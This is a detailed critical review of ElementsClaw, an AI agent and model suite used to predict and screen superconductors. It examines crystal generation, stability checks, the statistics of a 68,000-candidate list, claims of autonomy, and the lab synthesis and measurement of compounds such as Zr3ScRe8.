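The user supplied nearly all the criteria. The agent turned them into working code, queried the databases and reported the counts much faster than a researcher could have by hand. It also used some judgement to suggest zirconium and fill gaps in the instructions. For instance, the user did not say which elements were toxic. The final 53 contain no arsenic, cadmium or lead, so the agent may have applied a broader definition of "toxic" than the one in its instructions for reading papers.

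Whoever wrote the fourth request knew the field well enough to anticipate mismatched formulas, high-pressure phases and structures that exist only on a computer. The dialogue doesn't show whether the agent would have thought of these problems without being told.

In the main text, Li and colleagues give the agent more credit. They write that ElementsClaw "implements a multi-step automated filtering pipeline" and nominates two systems for laboratory work, hafnium–zirconium–rhenium and zirconium–vanadium–rhenium. The filtering was automated in the sense that software ran it. The zirconium–vanadium–rhenium system follows from Zr2VRe3, but no step in the dialogue combines hafnium with zirconium. Elsewhere they say, more accurately, that the agent plans and acts "in response to user instructions".

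Their abstracts, by contrast, have shifted towards describing the work as more autonomous. An early one, *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Materials Discovery*, described the work as a step towards "integrated and human interactive discovery". The later conference abstract, *ElementsClaw*, drops that phrase and calls the approach "autonomously orchestrated", but still says the researchers made the compounds "guided by the agent's reasoning".

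News reports on 3 July went further. iFeng's technology desk called the discovery autonomous and wrongly credited the agent with the laboratory tests. TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site, used "autonomously" in its headline but not in the article. Yicai's bulletin on DAMO's announcement did not use the word. Chang described a tool that proposes candidates for laboratories to test, and 赵 wrote that scientists had used the agent to make the predictions. Chang's and 赵's descriptions fit the published dialogue best, although 赵 also credited the agent with designing experiments, and the dialogue contains no experimental plan.

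## Generating crystal structures and checking their stability

The 981 untested materials came from databases that already listed a crystal structure for each. To search beyond the databases, the agent has to start from a chemical formula alone. Elements-G proposes a structure for the formula, and Elements-E checks whether that structure is stable. The agent found HfZrRe4 and the two related compounds this way.

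### From noise to a crystal

Elements-G is a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to a known crystal until nothing of the original remains, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate a crystal, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. The formula fixes which atoms are in the cell, and the model generates the three lattice vectors and the position of every atom.

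Jiao, Huang and colleagues introduced a model of this kind, called DiffCSP, in *Crystal Structure Prediction by Joint Equivariant Diffusion* (2023). They compared it with USPEX, an older program that searches for low-energy structures using DFT. Given 20 attempts at each of 15 compounds, DiffCSP found the correct structure for 11 and USPEX for 8. DiffCSP took about 10 seconds per compound, and USPEX took 12.5 hours.

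Li and colleagues, two of whom helped develop DiffCSP, kept DiffCSP's general scheme but replaced its network with Elements. Elements had already learned during pretraining to remove noise from distorted crystals. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned it on MP-20, a set of about 45,000 crystals with at most 20 atoms per cell.

DiffCSP uses fractional coordinates, which give an atom's position as a fraction of the length of each side of the cell. An atom at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is at the centre of the cell, whatever the cell's size. Elements-G uses Cartesian coordinates, which are distances along three perpendicular axes. Forces and distances between atoms are defined in ordinary space, and pretraining also added noise there, so Elements-G can reuse what the network learned.

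Fractional coordinates, though, make it easier to handle a repeating crystal, in which an atom that leaves through one face of the cell re-enters through the opposite face. When Jiao and colleagues replaced DiffCSP's noise, which wraps around the cell in this way, with ordinary noise, its success rate fell from 51.5% to 34.1%. Elements-G uses ordinary noise and moves stray atoms back into the cell only at the end. It still does better than DiffCSP, probably because of its pretrained network. Li and colleagues report no version without pretraining or with fractional coordinates, so it is unclear how much each change contributes.

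Cartesian noise also needs a sensible starting size. Noise centred on zero would produce very short lattice vectors and a cell with almost no volume. The atoms would overlap, and each would have an unmanageable number of neighbours within the network's cutoff distance. Elements-G therefore borrows an idea from MatterGen, Microsoft's crystal generator, and centres the noise on a cube that grows with the number of atoms, N:

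μ = (cN)^(1/3)  and  σ = (νN)^(1/3)

Here μ is the side of the cube, σ is the typical size of the random changes to it, and c and ν are constants based on the training crystals. Partway through the noising, the lattice L and the positions X are:

L = √a × L₀ + (1 − √a) × μI + √(1 − a) × σ × noise

X = √a × X₀ + (1 − √a) × μ/2 + √(1 − a) × noise

L₀ and X₀ describe the original crystal, and I is the identity matrix, so μI is a cube of side μ. The number a falls from 1, where the crystal is unchanged, to 0, where only noise remains. At 0, the cell is a randomly distorted cube with the atoms scattered around its centre.

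Each atom in HfZrRe4 takes up about 17 cubic ångströms, so a 12-atom cell has a volume of just over 200 cubic ångströms. A cube of that volume has sides of about 5.9 Å. But the published settings list c = 2, which would make the sides only 2.9 Å, and the accompanying text gives an even smaller c. The model may use rescaled lengths internally, or the values may be misprints.

Each step of generation has two parts:

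1. **The corrector** moves the atoms against the predicted noise and adds a small random kick, which can free them from a poor arrangement. It leaves the lattice alone, because Li and colleagues consider the positions harder to get right.
2. **The predictor** runs the network again on the corrected positions, then removes one step's worth of noise from both the positions and the lattice, with no new randomness.

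Generating a structure for Zr2VRe3 in this way took about five minutes.

### How often the structure is right

The standard test gives the model a formula and compares the crystal it generates with a reference structure. *Crystalite* (2026), which describes another generator, defines the match rate as the share of test formulas for which pymatgen's comparison tool finds a match. The usual tolerances are loose, allowing cell lengths to differ by 30%, angles by 10°, and atoms to be out of place by half the typical spacing between atoms, or roughly 1.3 Å in HfZrRe4. Elements-G's matches on MP-20 are much closer, with a typical displacement of 3.3% of the spacing, which would be less than 0.1 Å in HfZrRe4.

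Li and colleagues list these match rates for one attempt per formula:

| Model | MP-20 | MPTS-52 |
|---|---|---|
| CDVAE | 33.9% | 5.34% |
| DiffCSP | 51.49% | 12.19% |
| FlowMM | 61.39% | 17.54% |
| CrystalFlow | 62.02% | 22.71% |
| CrysBFN | 64.35% | 20.52% |
| Elements-G | 66.4% | 24.95% |

MPTS-52 contains 40,476 crystals with up to 52 atoms per cell. Elements-G doubles DiffCSP's score on this dataset but still gets three in four formulas wrong. Each extra atom adds three coordinates to predict, and Jiao and colleagues found that all the methods they tested did worse as cells grew. They also split MPTS-52 by date, which adds to the difficulty because models train on older crystals and are tested on newer ones.

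The agent's version of Elements-G was fine-tuned only on MP-20, a dataset of crystals with at most 20 atoms per unit cell, so there is little reason to trust its proposals for larger cells. Hf21Re25 has 46 atoms in its formula, well over that limit, but the agent took its structure from a database rather than generating it.

Some of the structures counted as failures may be real crystals. *All that structure matches does not glitter* (2025) counts 37,217 different formulas among the 45,229 structures in MP-20, which means many formulas have more than one polymorph. The usual match rate accepts only one of them as correct. *OMatG-flash* (2026) calls this measure flawed and recommends one that searches all the generated structures for a match to each reference. However, a valid polymorph can still mislead a search for superconductors if it is not the one that forms in the furnace.

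With 20 attempts per formula, DiffCSP's match rate rises to 77.93% on MP-20 and 34.02% on MPTS-52. The right structure then has to be picked out of the 20, which an energy model such as Elements-E could do. Li and colleagues do not say how many structures the agent generated for each formula.

The comparison may also overstate Elements-G's performance. The crystals in both benchmarks come from the Materials Project, as do about 200,000 of the stable structures used to pretrain Elements. Elements was pretrained to remove noise from those structures, which is very close to the task in the test. Its pretraining data therefore probably included many of the test crystals, and the paper reports no check for this. On MPTS-52, such an overlap would also defeat the purpose of splitting the data by date.

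Even without that problem, the lead on MP-20 is small. *Discovering Crystal Structure Prediction Algorithms with an AI Co-Scientist* (2026) reports 66.22% for FlowMM before removing chemically or structurally invalid crystals, almost five points more than in the table above. *Zatom-2* (2026) reports 66.09% for Crystalite, a deliberately lightweight model, with matches about as precise as those of Elements-G. *Nahual* (2026), published in November, reports 67.4% with less precise matches. Elements-G is among the best generators of 2026, but several others are about as good.

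### Formation energy and the convex hull

Elements-E estimates a crystal's energy. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 12 million DFT calculations from the MPtrj and sAlex datasets. A compound with a negative formation energy can still break down into other compounds, so the agent also checks it against the convex hull.

For two elements, the hull can be drawn on a graph with composition along the bottom and formation energy up the side. Each known compound is a point, and the hull is like a string pulled tight underneath the points. A compound on the string is stable. A compound above the string could release energy by splitting into the compounds at either end of the stretch below it.

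Suppose that elements A and B form one stable compound, AB, at −0.40 eV per atom, and that the model proposes A3B. Four atoms of A3B could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, whose formation energy is zero. Half the atoms would then be at −0.40 and half at 0:

hull energy = ½ × (−0.40) + ½ × 0 = −0.20 eV per atom

If Elements-E predicts −0.17 eV per atom for A3B, the compound's energy above hull is −0.17 − (−0.20) = 0.03 eV per atom. This is within the agent's limit of 0.05, so A3B passes, even though splitting into more stable phases would release energy.

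A limit above zero makes sense because the calculations contain errors and because some materials last indefinitely without being the most stable form. Diamond, for example, has an energy about 0.02 eV per atom above graphite's. With three elements, the hull becomes a surface over a triangle of compositions, and a candidate can split into as many as three other compounds.

Whether a candidate looks stable depends on which competitors are in the list. If AB were missing from the example, the hull at A3B would be at zero, and A3B would look stable. A missing competitor can never make a candidate look less stable. The agent takes its competitors from what Li and colleagues call "our filtered comprehensive superconductor dataset". If the filter removed stable compounds that do not superconduct, the hull would be too high in places and the agent would accept too many candidates.

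The team also set the zero point for formation energy in a slightly unusual way, by fitting a reference energy for each element to the training data instead of using the calculated energies of the pure elements. This does not change a candidate's distance from the hull as long as all the competing materials have the same references, because any shift cancels out. But it can change whether the formation energy is negative, which is the agent's other test of stability.

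The paper gives no average error for Elements-E's hull distances. In the example, an error of just over 0.02 eV per atom would change a pass to a rejection.

### Searching hafnium, zirconium and rhenium

The agent first looked up what was already known about the three metals and found four reported superconductors, HfRe2, ZrRe2, Hf5Re24 and Zr5Re24, each containing only two elements. It then used Elements-G to generate structures across a grid of formulas HfₐZr_bRe_c, where a + b + c = 12.

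Twelve atoms can be divided among three elements in 91 ways, of which 55 use all three elements, 33 use two and 3 use only one. If each structure took five minutes, as Zr2VRe3 did, the 55 three-element formulas would take less than five hours. The grid cannot include compounds with larger formulas, such as Hf5Re24, which has 29 atoms.

The agent kept structures that passed its two stability tests, then favoured those with a predicted Tc above 4 K and a good score from Elements-C. Li and colleagues also coloured a map of the whole system with a combined score:

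score = 0.5 × Tc − 0.25 × E_form − 0.25 × E_hull

They rescaled each quantity before combining them, so that its lowest value on the map became 0 and its highest became 1. The best possible score is 0.5, for a composition with the highest Tc and the lowest value of both energies. A composition with the highest Tc and the highest value of both energies scores 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, the same as one with the lowest Tc and the lowest value of both energies. The score alone therefore cannot separate an unstable crystal with a high Tc from a stable one with a low Tc, so the fixed energy limits are needed to tell them apart.

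The search selected three compositions:

| Formula | Hf, Zr and Re atoms in the cell | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ZrRe2 | 0, 4, 8 | known superconductor |
| HfZr3Re8 | 1, 3, 8 | selected |
| HfZrRe4 | 2, 2, 8 | selected |
| Hf3ZrRe8 | 3, 1, 8 | selected |
| HfRe2 | 4, 0, 8 | known superconductor |
| HfZrRe | 4, 4, 4 | rejected as unstable |

These are the only three formulas on the grid that combine eight rhenium atoms with both other metals. They lie on a straight line between ZrRe2 and HfRe2, which also have 12 atoms in their unit cells. Zirconium and hafnium are chemically very similar and have atoms of almost the same size, so swapping one for the other should raise the energy only slightly. The agent's choice is sensible, but a metallurgist who knew the two end compounds could have made it without a generator.

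The paper does not report how many of the 55 formulas passed each filter. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether the models selected this line from many plausible options or almost everything else was unstable.

### Two judgements about stability

Elements-E predicted that HfZrRe would be more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, over twice the limit. The team made it anyway to test the prediction, and it separated into several phases, as expected. This result is useful, but it is only one case, and an easy one because the predicted instability was large. The team reports no attempt to make a rejected composition close to the limit, where mistakes are most likely.

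The GNoME collection already listed Zr4VRe7 with an orthorhombic structure, whose cell is a rectangular box with three unequal sides. The agent proposed a hexagonal structure and predicted that it had a lower energy. The two structures have the same formula, so their energies can be compared directly, without a convex hull.

A structure in a computed database can easily fail to be the most stable one, because the usual calculation moves the atoms downhill in energy from a starting guess and stops at the first low point, even if a deeper one exists elsewhere. A generator provides other starting points. X-ray measurements later supported the hexagonal structure, but Li and colleagues do not publish the two structures' energies, so the size of the predicted difference is unknown.

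### Random mixing and temperature

The main weakness of this method is that it compares perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero. In a real sample of HfZrRe4, hafnium and zirconium could instead share the same sites at random, forming a solid solution.

Random mixing becomes more favourable as the temperature rises. At a temperature T, the stable state is the one with the lowest free energy, E − TS, where S is the entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are possible. In HfZrRe4, a third of the atoms are hafnium or zirconium, in equal numbers. If they mix completely at random, the entropy per atom is:

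S = ⅓ × k × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. This lowers the free energy as follows:

| Temperature | Reduction in free energy |
|---|---|
| 300 K | 0.006 eV per atom |
| 1,000 K | 0.020 eV per atom |
| 2,000 K | 0.040 eV per atom |

Compounds like these solidify from the melt above 2,000 K, where the effect is nearly as large as the agent's stability limit. A random mixture that was 0.03 eV per atom above the hull at absolute zero could be stable at that temperature, and fast cooling could preserve the disorder. An ordered crystal would form only if ordering lowered the energy by more than this, which seems unlikely for two metals as similar as hafnium and zirconium. The calculation also leaves out the entropy of atomic vibrations, which can favour one structure over another.

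A solid solution does not need a simple ratio of hafnium to zirconium. The three selected formulas may be points on a continuous range between ZrRe2 and HfRe2, which would affect how new they are as compounds. Physicists usually model such a mixture by scattering the atoms through a much larger cell, but Elements-G is least reliable for large cells.

Zr4VRe7 raises the same question, since its formula is that of ZrRe2 with one in eight rhenium atoms replaced by vanadium. If the vanadium were spread randomly over the rhenium sites, the entropy would lower the free energy by about 0.043 eV per atom at 2,000 K. ZrRe2 is also hexagonal, so the hexagonal symmetry of Zr4VRe7 might come from ZrRe2 and is not enough to show that the vanadium atoms are where the agent put them.

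## What the list of 68,000 candidates means

After testing compounds in two small families of metals, Li and colleagues ran Elements-T and Elements-C over 2.4 million crystals from the network's pretraining data and identified about 68,000 of them, or 2.8%, as likely superconductors. They don't restate the cut-offs for this sweep, but they presumably used the agent's stored rule, which accepts a crystal if its predicted Tc is above 4 K and its confidence score is above 0.5. Under that rule, a crystal with a score of 0.51 counts as a "high-confidence superconductor". Elsewhere they call the 68,000 "potential" candidates, which is a better description.

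It is also unclear which crystals the sweep covered. Li and colleagues write that it covered "all 2.4 million equilibrium crystals in the pretraining corpus", yet they count 5.75 million stable crystals in that corpus. They may have removed duplicates. One of their sources consists of snapshots of crystals on their way to a stable shape, so it can hold several nearly identical copies of one material. Or they may have skipped the 3.3 million crystals from the NOMAD repository, which would also leave about 2.4 million. In that case, the list of 68,000 may count some materials more than once.

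### Speed compared with DFT

The sweep of 2.4 million crystals took 28 hours of computing on Nvidia H20 processors, or about 0.04 seconds per crystal. Li and colleagues estimate that the standard calculation takes two days per crystal, so running it on all of them one after another would take 13,000 years. They put the speedup at nearly 80,000 times, based on the two seconds that three of the tools need for Zr2VRe3. At the speed of the sweep, the speedup is about four million times.

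These ratios leave out the computing time needed to build the model. Pretraining alone took about 18,300 GPU hours, about 650 times as long as the sweep. Spread over 2.4 million crystals, that adds 27 seconds to each, but the model is still more than 6,000 times faster than a two-day calculation. Elements-T was also trained on thousands of the slow calculations it replaces, and other groups had already used DFT to work out the crystal structures in the sweep. Li and colleagues don't say what hardware the two-day figure assumes.

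The slow calculation also shows how the crystal vibrates, and therefore whether a small push would make it collapse into another structure. Elements-T only estimates a few final numbers, and the sweep as described did not include the stability tool, Elements-E.

Physicists discard unsuitable materials first and save the most expensive calculations for the best ones, so they don't spend two days on every crystal in a database. *Charting the landscape of Bardeen-Cooper-Schrieffer superconductors in experimentally known compounds* describes a search of this kind, which calculated Tc for 4,533 non-magnetic metals and then studied the most promising 250 in detail. The ElementsClaw sweep covered about 500 times as many crystals. But the smaller search started from compounds known from experiments, calculated the electron-phonon coupling of each metal directly, and left out magnetic materials, which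 the Elements tools often get wrong.

### Predicted and known superconductors

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that the candidates expand "known superconducting space by orders of magnitude". They are comparing 68,000 predictions with the roughly 2,000 ordered crystals in SuperCon. The ratio is 34, or about one and a half orders of magnitude.

The larger problem with the comparison is that researchers have made each of the 2,000 materials and measured its Tc, while almost all of the 68,000 are only predictions. The ratio also depends heavily on which measurements one counts, since the 68,000 are only about twice SuperCon's full 33,000 records.

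Some of the candidates are probably known superconductors too. Li and colleagues don't describe removing these from the list, and they found 158 known superconductors in their much smaller first search.

Zhao reports that the team made four of the 68,000 candidates, but according to the paper, only Zr3ScRe8 came from the sweep. The team found the other three earlier, through the first database search and the work on the two metal families.

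### How many candidates are likely to be real

The accuracy of the list depends on how common superconductors are among the crystals that Elements-C judges, those with a predicted Tc above 4 K. On its validation set, the classifier accepted 98.7% of superconductors and 4.3% of other materials. If 5% of 10,000 crystals were superconductors, it would accept about 494 of the 500 superconductors and about 413 of the other 9,500 crystals. Only 54% of the accepted crystals would then be superconductors.

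In general, if p is the share of crystals that superconduct and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of accepted crystals that are real superconductors is:

real share = 0.987p / [0.987p + f(1 − p)]

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the validation set probably contained only about 38 distinct non-superconductors. If the classifier's false alarms came from two of those 38, the true rate could be as high as about 18%. The last column of the table uses this 18% figure.

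| Superconductors among the crystals judged (p) | Real share of the list, f = 4.3% | Number out of 68,000 | Real share of the list, f = 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 90% | 61,000 | 69% |
| 16% | 81% | 55,000 | 51% |
| 5% | 54% | 37,000 | 22% |
| 1% | 19% | 13,000 | 5% |

The first row uses the share of superconductors among the 543 materials with a verdict in the literature search. The second uses the share among those with the lowest predicted Tc, which may be more like the typical candidate. More than half of the earlier shortlist of 53 have a predicted Tc below 6 K. Neither share necessarily applies to the sweep, because physicists had chosen which of the 543 materials to test, while computer programs generated many of the 2.4 million crystals.

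Knowing how many of the 2.4 million crystals had a predicted Tc above 4 K would narrow the range considerably. With a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, the classifier would have to judge about 1.3 million crystals to accept 68,000 if only 1% were superconductors. That is more than half of the collection, compared with 2% in the first search, so the 19% figure is implausibly low. With a false-alarm rate of 18% and the same 1%, it would have to judge only about 360,000. The list could therefore still be mostly wrong, but only if the classifier does much worse on these crystals than it did in validation.

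There is some evidence that the tools treat the new crystals differently. If 2% of the 2.4 million had passed the temperature cut, as in the first search, about 51,000 would have been left for Elements-C to evaluate. Elements-C accepted 68,000, so a larger share must have passed. The computed databases may contain more metals of the right kind, since the first search included many oxides and other insulators. Or Elements-T may overestimate Tc more often for crystals that nobody has made. Li and colleagues' published figures fit either explanation.

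Even a real superconductor on the list may have a lower Tc than predicted. Two of the four announced compounds superconduct only below 4 K, the minimum predicted Tc.

### Crystals unlike the training examples

The classifier was trained on 543 compounds, nearly all of which chemists had made. Its error rates could be higher in the sweep.

The crystals judged in the sweep may include fewer obvious insulators than the training set did. The classifier would then face more ordinary metals, which are harder to rule out as superconductors.

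Some of the 68,000 crystals may not exist. Elements-C was not trained on any examples labelled "impossible to make". Its pretraining data include crystals with an energy above hull of up to 0.08 eV per atom, while the agent's limit for a new compound is 0.05. Unless Li and colleagues applied a stricter filter before the sweep, some of the candidates would fail the agent's stability test. Others may have the wrong structure, as Zr4VRe7 did in the GNoME collection, and a prediction for the wrong structure is a poor guide to the material that forms in a furnace.

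The classifier learned from 158 superconductors, so it has too few examples of some families and must extrapolate for most combinations of elements. It already wrongly gives high scores to several compounds of magnetic rare earths, and it could make the same mistake many more times in a collection of millions of crystals.

Elements' pretraining data included the crystals in the sweep. This should help the model interpret their shapes, but not predict which of them superconduct.

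### From the list to Zr3ScRe8

Li and colleagues show only 49 of the 68,000 candidates in the paper, the ones with the highest predicted Tc after they removed every compound containing hydrogen or boron. They don't explain the exclusion. Compounds of such light elements may have filled the top of the ranking, and many hydrogen-rich ones superconduct only under extreme pressure. Excluding boron is harder to justify, since it would rule out the superconductor magnesium diboride.

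To choose what to make in the laboratory, the team started from compounds that had already worked and applied two rules, rather than simply taking the candidate with the highest prediction. A new compound had to keep the rhenium-rich hexagonal framework of the earlier ones, and any substitution had to leave the rhenium atoms in place. The second rule fits their previous results. The compounds of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium keep all their rhenium and superconduct near 6 K, whereas Zr4VRe7, in which vanadium replaces one rhenium atom in eight, reaches only 3.5 K.

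The search produced five main suggestions, all with a predicted Tc above 9 K. Each can be described as ZrRe2 with some of its zirconium replaced:

| Compound | Replacement | Share of zirconium replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | scandium | one quarter |
| ZrScRe4 | scandium | one half |
| ZrSc3Re8 | scandium | three quarters |
| LuZrRe4 | lutetium | one half |
| TmZrRe4 | thulium | one half |

The team chose Zr3ScRe8 because it had the highest predicted Tc of the three scandium compounds. It superconducts at about 6.5 K, at least 2.5 K below the prediction. TmZrRe4 looks like a poor choice by comparison, because thulium is usually magnetic in metals.

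Li and colleagues present this result as proof that ElementsClaw can reduce a "68,000-candidate landscape" to one confirmed superconductor. But most of the narrowing came from the two rules, which were based on experiments on a handful of related metals. Scandium is zirconium's neighbour in the periodic table, so a chemist modifying ZrRe2 would probably have considered it without the list. The five compounds also may not all have been on the list. Li and colleagues describe them in the results as products of the large search, but in the discussion they mention swapping atoms site by site, which could also have produced new structures.

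Zr3ScRe8 is weak evidence about the other candidates. The team had already found superconductors in the same family, so Zr3ScRe8 was much more likely to superconduct than a typical candidate.

### The open database

Accounts of DAMO's free online database differ. Li and colleagues describe it as the complete dataset of screened superconductors, while 赵 describes a database of all 2.4 million crystals. A file of the 68,000 accepted crystals would give a laboratory a list of possible targets. Predictions for all 2.4 million would also show how many crystals passed the temperature cut, and would let users set a confidence threshold stricter than 0.5.

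Either version needs further filtering before anyone buys materials. Li and colleagues report no literature review of the 68,000 like the one in their first search. A user would have to check whether someone has already tested a compound, whether it is stable against competing compounds, and whether it contains magnetic atoms. A vibration calculation would be a sensible next step for the remaining candidates, since it takes two days of computing, while laboratory work takes weeks.

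赵 writes that many of the candidates are still unexplored. The most useful follow-up would test a random sample instead of the compounds that look best. If a group made 50 randomly chosen candidates and cooled them far enough, it should find about 45 superconductors if 90% of the candidates superconduct, 27 if 54% do, and 9 or 10 if 19% do. The sample could include only compounds that a laboratory can make, so it would not measure how many of the 68,000 cannot exist.

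## How the samples were made and tested for superconductivity

Lihong Wang, a physicist at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made and measured the samples under Shifeng Jin's supervision. Metals laboratories have used the same methods for decades, and Li and colleagues describe no role for the agent in this work. Wang melted eight compositions. Six superconducted, but Zr2VRe3 and HfZrRe did not.

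### Arc melting

An arc furnace melts metal with an electric discharge, much as a welder does. Wang used the same procedure for every sample:

1. Weigh powders of the pure metals inside a glove box filled with argon. Hot zirconium and hafnium react readily with oxygen, and as fine powders they can catch fire in air.
2. Mix the powders and press them into a 3-gram pellet, at a pressure of 2 tonnes per square centimetre.
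3. Put the pellet on a water-cooled copper hearth in argon and melt it with the arc. The copper stays cold enough not to melt or contaminate the sample.
4. Let the metal solidify, turn it over and melt it again, at least eight times in all.

The remelting evens out the composition. The underside of the pellet touches cold copper and may not melt fully the first time, and rhenium is about three times as dense as zirconium, so it tends to sink. Rhenium also melts at about 3,186 °C, above the 3,000 °C limit for arc melting in the agent's feasibility rules. Arc melting still works because the other metals melt first and the rhenium dissolves in them.

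Scandium is harder to handle because some of it can evaporate during eight melts. It boils at about 2,840 °C, below rhenium's melting point. A 3-gram pellet of Zr3ScRe8 contains about 75 milligrams of scandium, and losing a tenth of that would reduce the pellet's weight by 0.25%. Li and colleagues describe no weighing after melting and no chemical analysis of the finished metal, so the formulas give the proportions that went into the furnace. Their list of starting powders omits scandium, presumably by oversight.

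They describe no annealing either. Many laboratories anneal an arc-melted sample by keeping it hot for days, so that atoms frozen in random positions by fast cooling can move into their most stable arrangement.

Seven of the eight compositions needed no adjustment to the recipe. For Hf21Re25, melting the elements in the exact proportions gave a mixture of Hf21Re25 and HfRe2, a known superconductor with a higher Tc, which would have confused the measurements. Wang tried five starting ratios of hafnium to rhenium, from 1:1 to 1.4:1, and 1.2:1 gave the purest sample. X-ray measurements showed mainly Hf21Re25 with a trace of hafnium metal. Hafnium superconducts only below 0.12 K, so it cannot have caused the transition the team observed.

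Hf21Re25 has only 0.84 hafnium atoms per rhenium atom, so a melt with 1.2 should leave about 16% of the metal's weight as excess hafnium. Li and colleagues report a purity above 95% and do not explain the difference. Some hafnium may have escaped as vapour or spatter, or it may be in the sample in a form that X-rays detect poorly.

### X-ray diffraction and the fit to a structure

To find out which crystal had formed, the team ground the metal into powder and measured how it scattered X-rays. Parallel layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly only at angles where the waves from successive layers line up:

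λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. With X-rays from a copper source, λ is 1.54 Å, so layers 2.2 Å apart give sin θ = 0.35 and θ = 20.5°. A powder contains grains in every orientation, so all the sets of layers show up in one scan as a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights depend on which atoms are in the cell and where they are.

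Rietveld refinement, named after the Dutch crystallographer Hugo Rietveld, compares the whole scan with a model. A program starts from a proposed structure, calculates the scan it should produce, and adjusts the cell, the atomic positions and the background until the two agree as well as possible. The usual measure of the remaining disagreement is R_wp:

R_wp = √[ Σ w (y_obs − y_calc)² / Σ w y_obs² ]

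At each angle, y_obs is the measured intensity, y_calc is the calculated intensity, and the weight w is larger where the measurement is more precise. Li and colleagues report an R_wp of about 5% to 6% for the compounds where they give a value. This is a good fit for a laboratory instrument, and a completely wrong structure would rarely fit this well.

How good an R_wp of 5% is depends on the noise in the data. With an average of 400 X-ray counts at each angle, noise alone would give an R_wp of about 5%, so no model could do better. With 10,000 counts, noise would account for only 1%, and most of a 5% disagreement would come from faults in the model. A high background also lowers R_wp, because it increases the denominator but carries no information about the structure. Li and colleagues do not give the value expected from noise alone, which crystallographers usually report alongside R_wp.

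Diffraction reveals less about how two elements share the same sites. X-rays scatter from electrons, so the refinement can find at best an average number of electrons for each site. Zirconium has 40 electrons and scandium has 21. If scandium replaces a quarter of the zirconium in Zr3ScRe8, the average on those sites is about 35. The average would be the same if the sites held only zirconium and one in eight were empty. Hafnium and rhenium have 72 and 75 electrons, so the diffraction pattern would barely change if some of their atoms swapped places.

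Li and colleagues write that the refinement verifies that scandium occupies the zirconium sites. The refinement is good evidence that little scandium sits on the rhenium sites, because scandium has 21 electrons and rhenium has 75, so the difference would be obvious. But it does not show that the scandium atoms form a regular pattern. The four zirconium positions in the ZrRe2 cell are equivalent by symmetry, so a model that keeps the parent's full symmetry must put the same mixture of scandium and zirconium on all four, which describes a solid solution. Li and colleagues call three of their compounds "substitutional solid solutions", presumably the three made of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium.

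The paper assigns the parent phase to the space group (set of crystal symmetries) P6/mmm. Chemists usually assign ZrRe2 to a different one, P6₃/mmc, which rules out certain X-ray peaks that P6/mmm allows. This may only be a labelling mistake, but other researchers would need to know which structure the team used before repeating the fit.

A laboratory scan can miss an impurity that makes up a few percent of the sample, which matters a great deal for the next measurement.

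### Electrical resistance

Wang cut thin slices from the solid metal, polished them and attached four fine copper wires to each with silver paste. Two wires carried a current through the slice, and the other two measured the voltage between two points on it. Almost no current flows through the voltage wires, so the resistance of their contacts barely affects the result. With only two wires, the measurement would include contact resistance, which remains however cold the sample gets.

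As a sample of Zr3ScRe8 cools, its resistance starts to fall at 6.8 K, the onset temperature, and reaches zero at 6.0 K. Zero resistance requires only one connected superconducting path, so a thin network of superconducting impurity along the boundaries between grains can produce it.

The magnetic measurement gives 6.5 K for the same compound. Resistance can start to fall as soon as a few scattered regions superconduct, because current flows more easily through them, but these regions may be too small to produce a visible magnetic signal. The temperatures in the abstract fell between versions because the early values match the onsets in resistance and the later ones match the magnetic measurements. The lower values better describe the material as a whole.

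Li and colleagues explain the gap slightly differently, writing that zero resistance generally appears at a higher temperature than the magnetic signal because a continuous superconducting path forms first. That fits HfZrRe4, which reaches zero resistance at 6.1 K and has its magnetic transition at 5.9 K. It doesn't fit Zr3ScRe8, where resistance vanishes half a degree below the magnetic transition. This reverse order can occur when separate grains expel a field before they connect into a path. The two tests also used different pieces of material, a solid slice for resistance and packed powder for magnetism, and grinding can strain a metal enough to shift its Tc.

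The main text quotes resistance values for four compounds, but the supplement shows curves for only two, Zr3ScRe8 and Hf21Re25.

### Magnetic shielding

For the magnetic test, the team packed powder into a small cylindrical capsule and applied a weak oscillating field along its axis. In a superconductor, a changing field sets up currents that keep the field out. The instrument measures the resulting magnetisation, and dividing it by the applied field gives the susceptibility, χ. In the units Li and colleagues use, 4πχ is −1 for a material that keeps the field out completely and close to 0 for an ordinary metal. A value of −0.5 suggests about half the volume is shielded.

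The raw value overstates the shielding because of the sample's shape. Field lines that cannot enter a superconductor crowd around its sides, so the field at its surface is stronger than the field from the magnet, and the sample responds more strongly too. The effect is large for a flat disc facing the field and small for a long needle along it. A demagnetisation factor, N, describes the shape:

field acting on the sample = applied field − N × 4πM

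where M is the magnetisation, which is negative for a superconductor. Writing M in terms of each field in turn gives the correction:

4πχ_true = 4πχ_obs / (1 − N × 4πχ_obs)

For a cylinder of height H and diameter D, with the field along its axis, Li and colleagues use

N = 1 / (1 + 1.6 H/D)

This formula almost certainly comes from *Effective Demagnetizing Factors of Diamagnetic Samples of Various Shapes* (2017), in which Prozorov and Kogan numerically calculated the magnetic field around perfectly diamagnetic objects of many shapes.

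Take a sample as tall as it is wide. N is 1/2.6, or 0.385. If the instrument gives −0.75, the denominator is 1 + 0.385 × 0.75 = 1.289, and the corrected value is −0.58. Other shapes with the same reading give:

| Height ÷ diameter | N | Corrected value for a reading of −0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.556 | −0.53 |
| 1 | 0.385 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.238 | −0.64 |

A perfect superconductor as tall as it is wide would give a reading of −1.63, so an uncorrected shielding fraction can exceed 100%. The main text reports a shielding fraction above 70% for Zr4VRe7, but the corrected value in the supplement is 57%.

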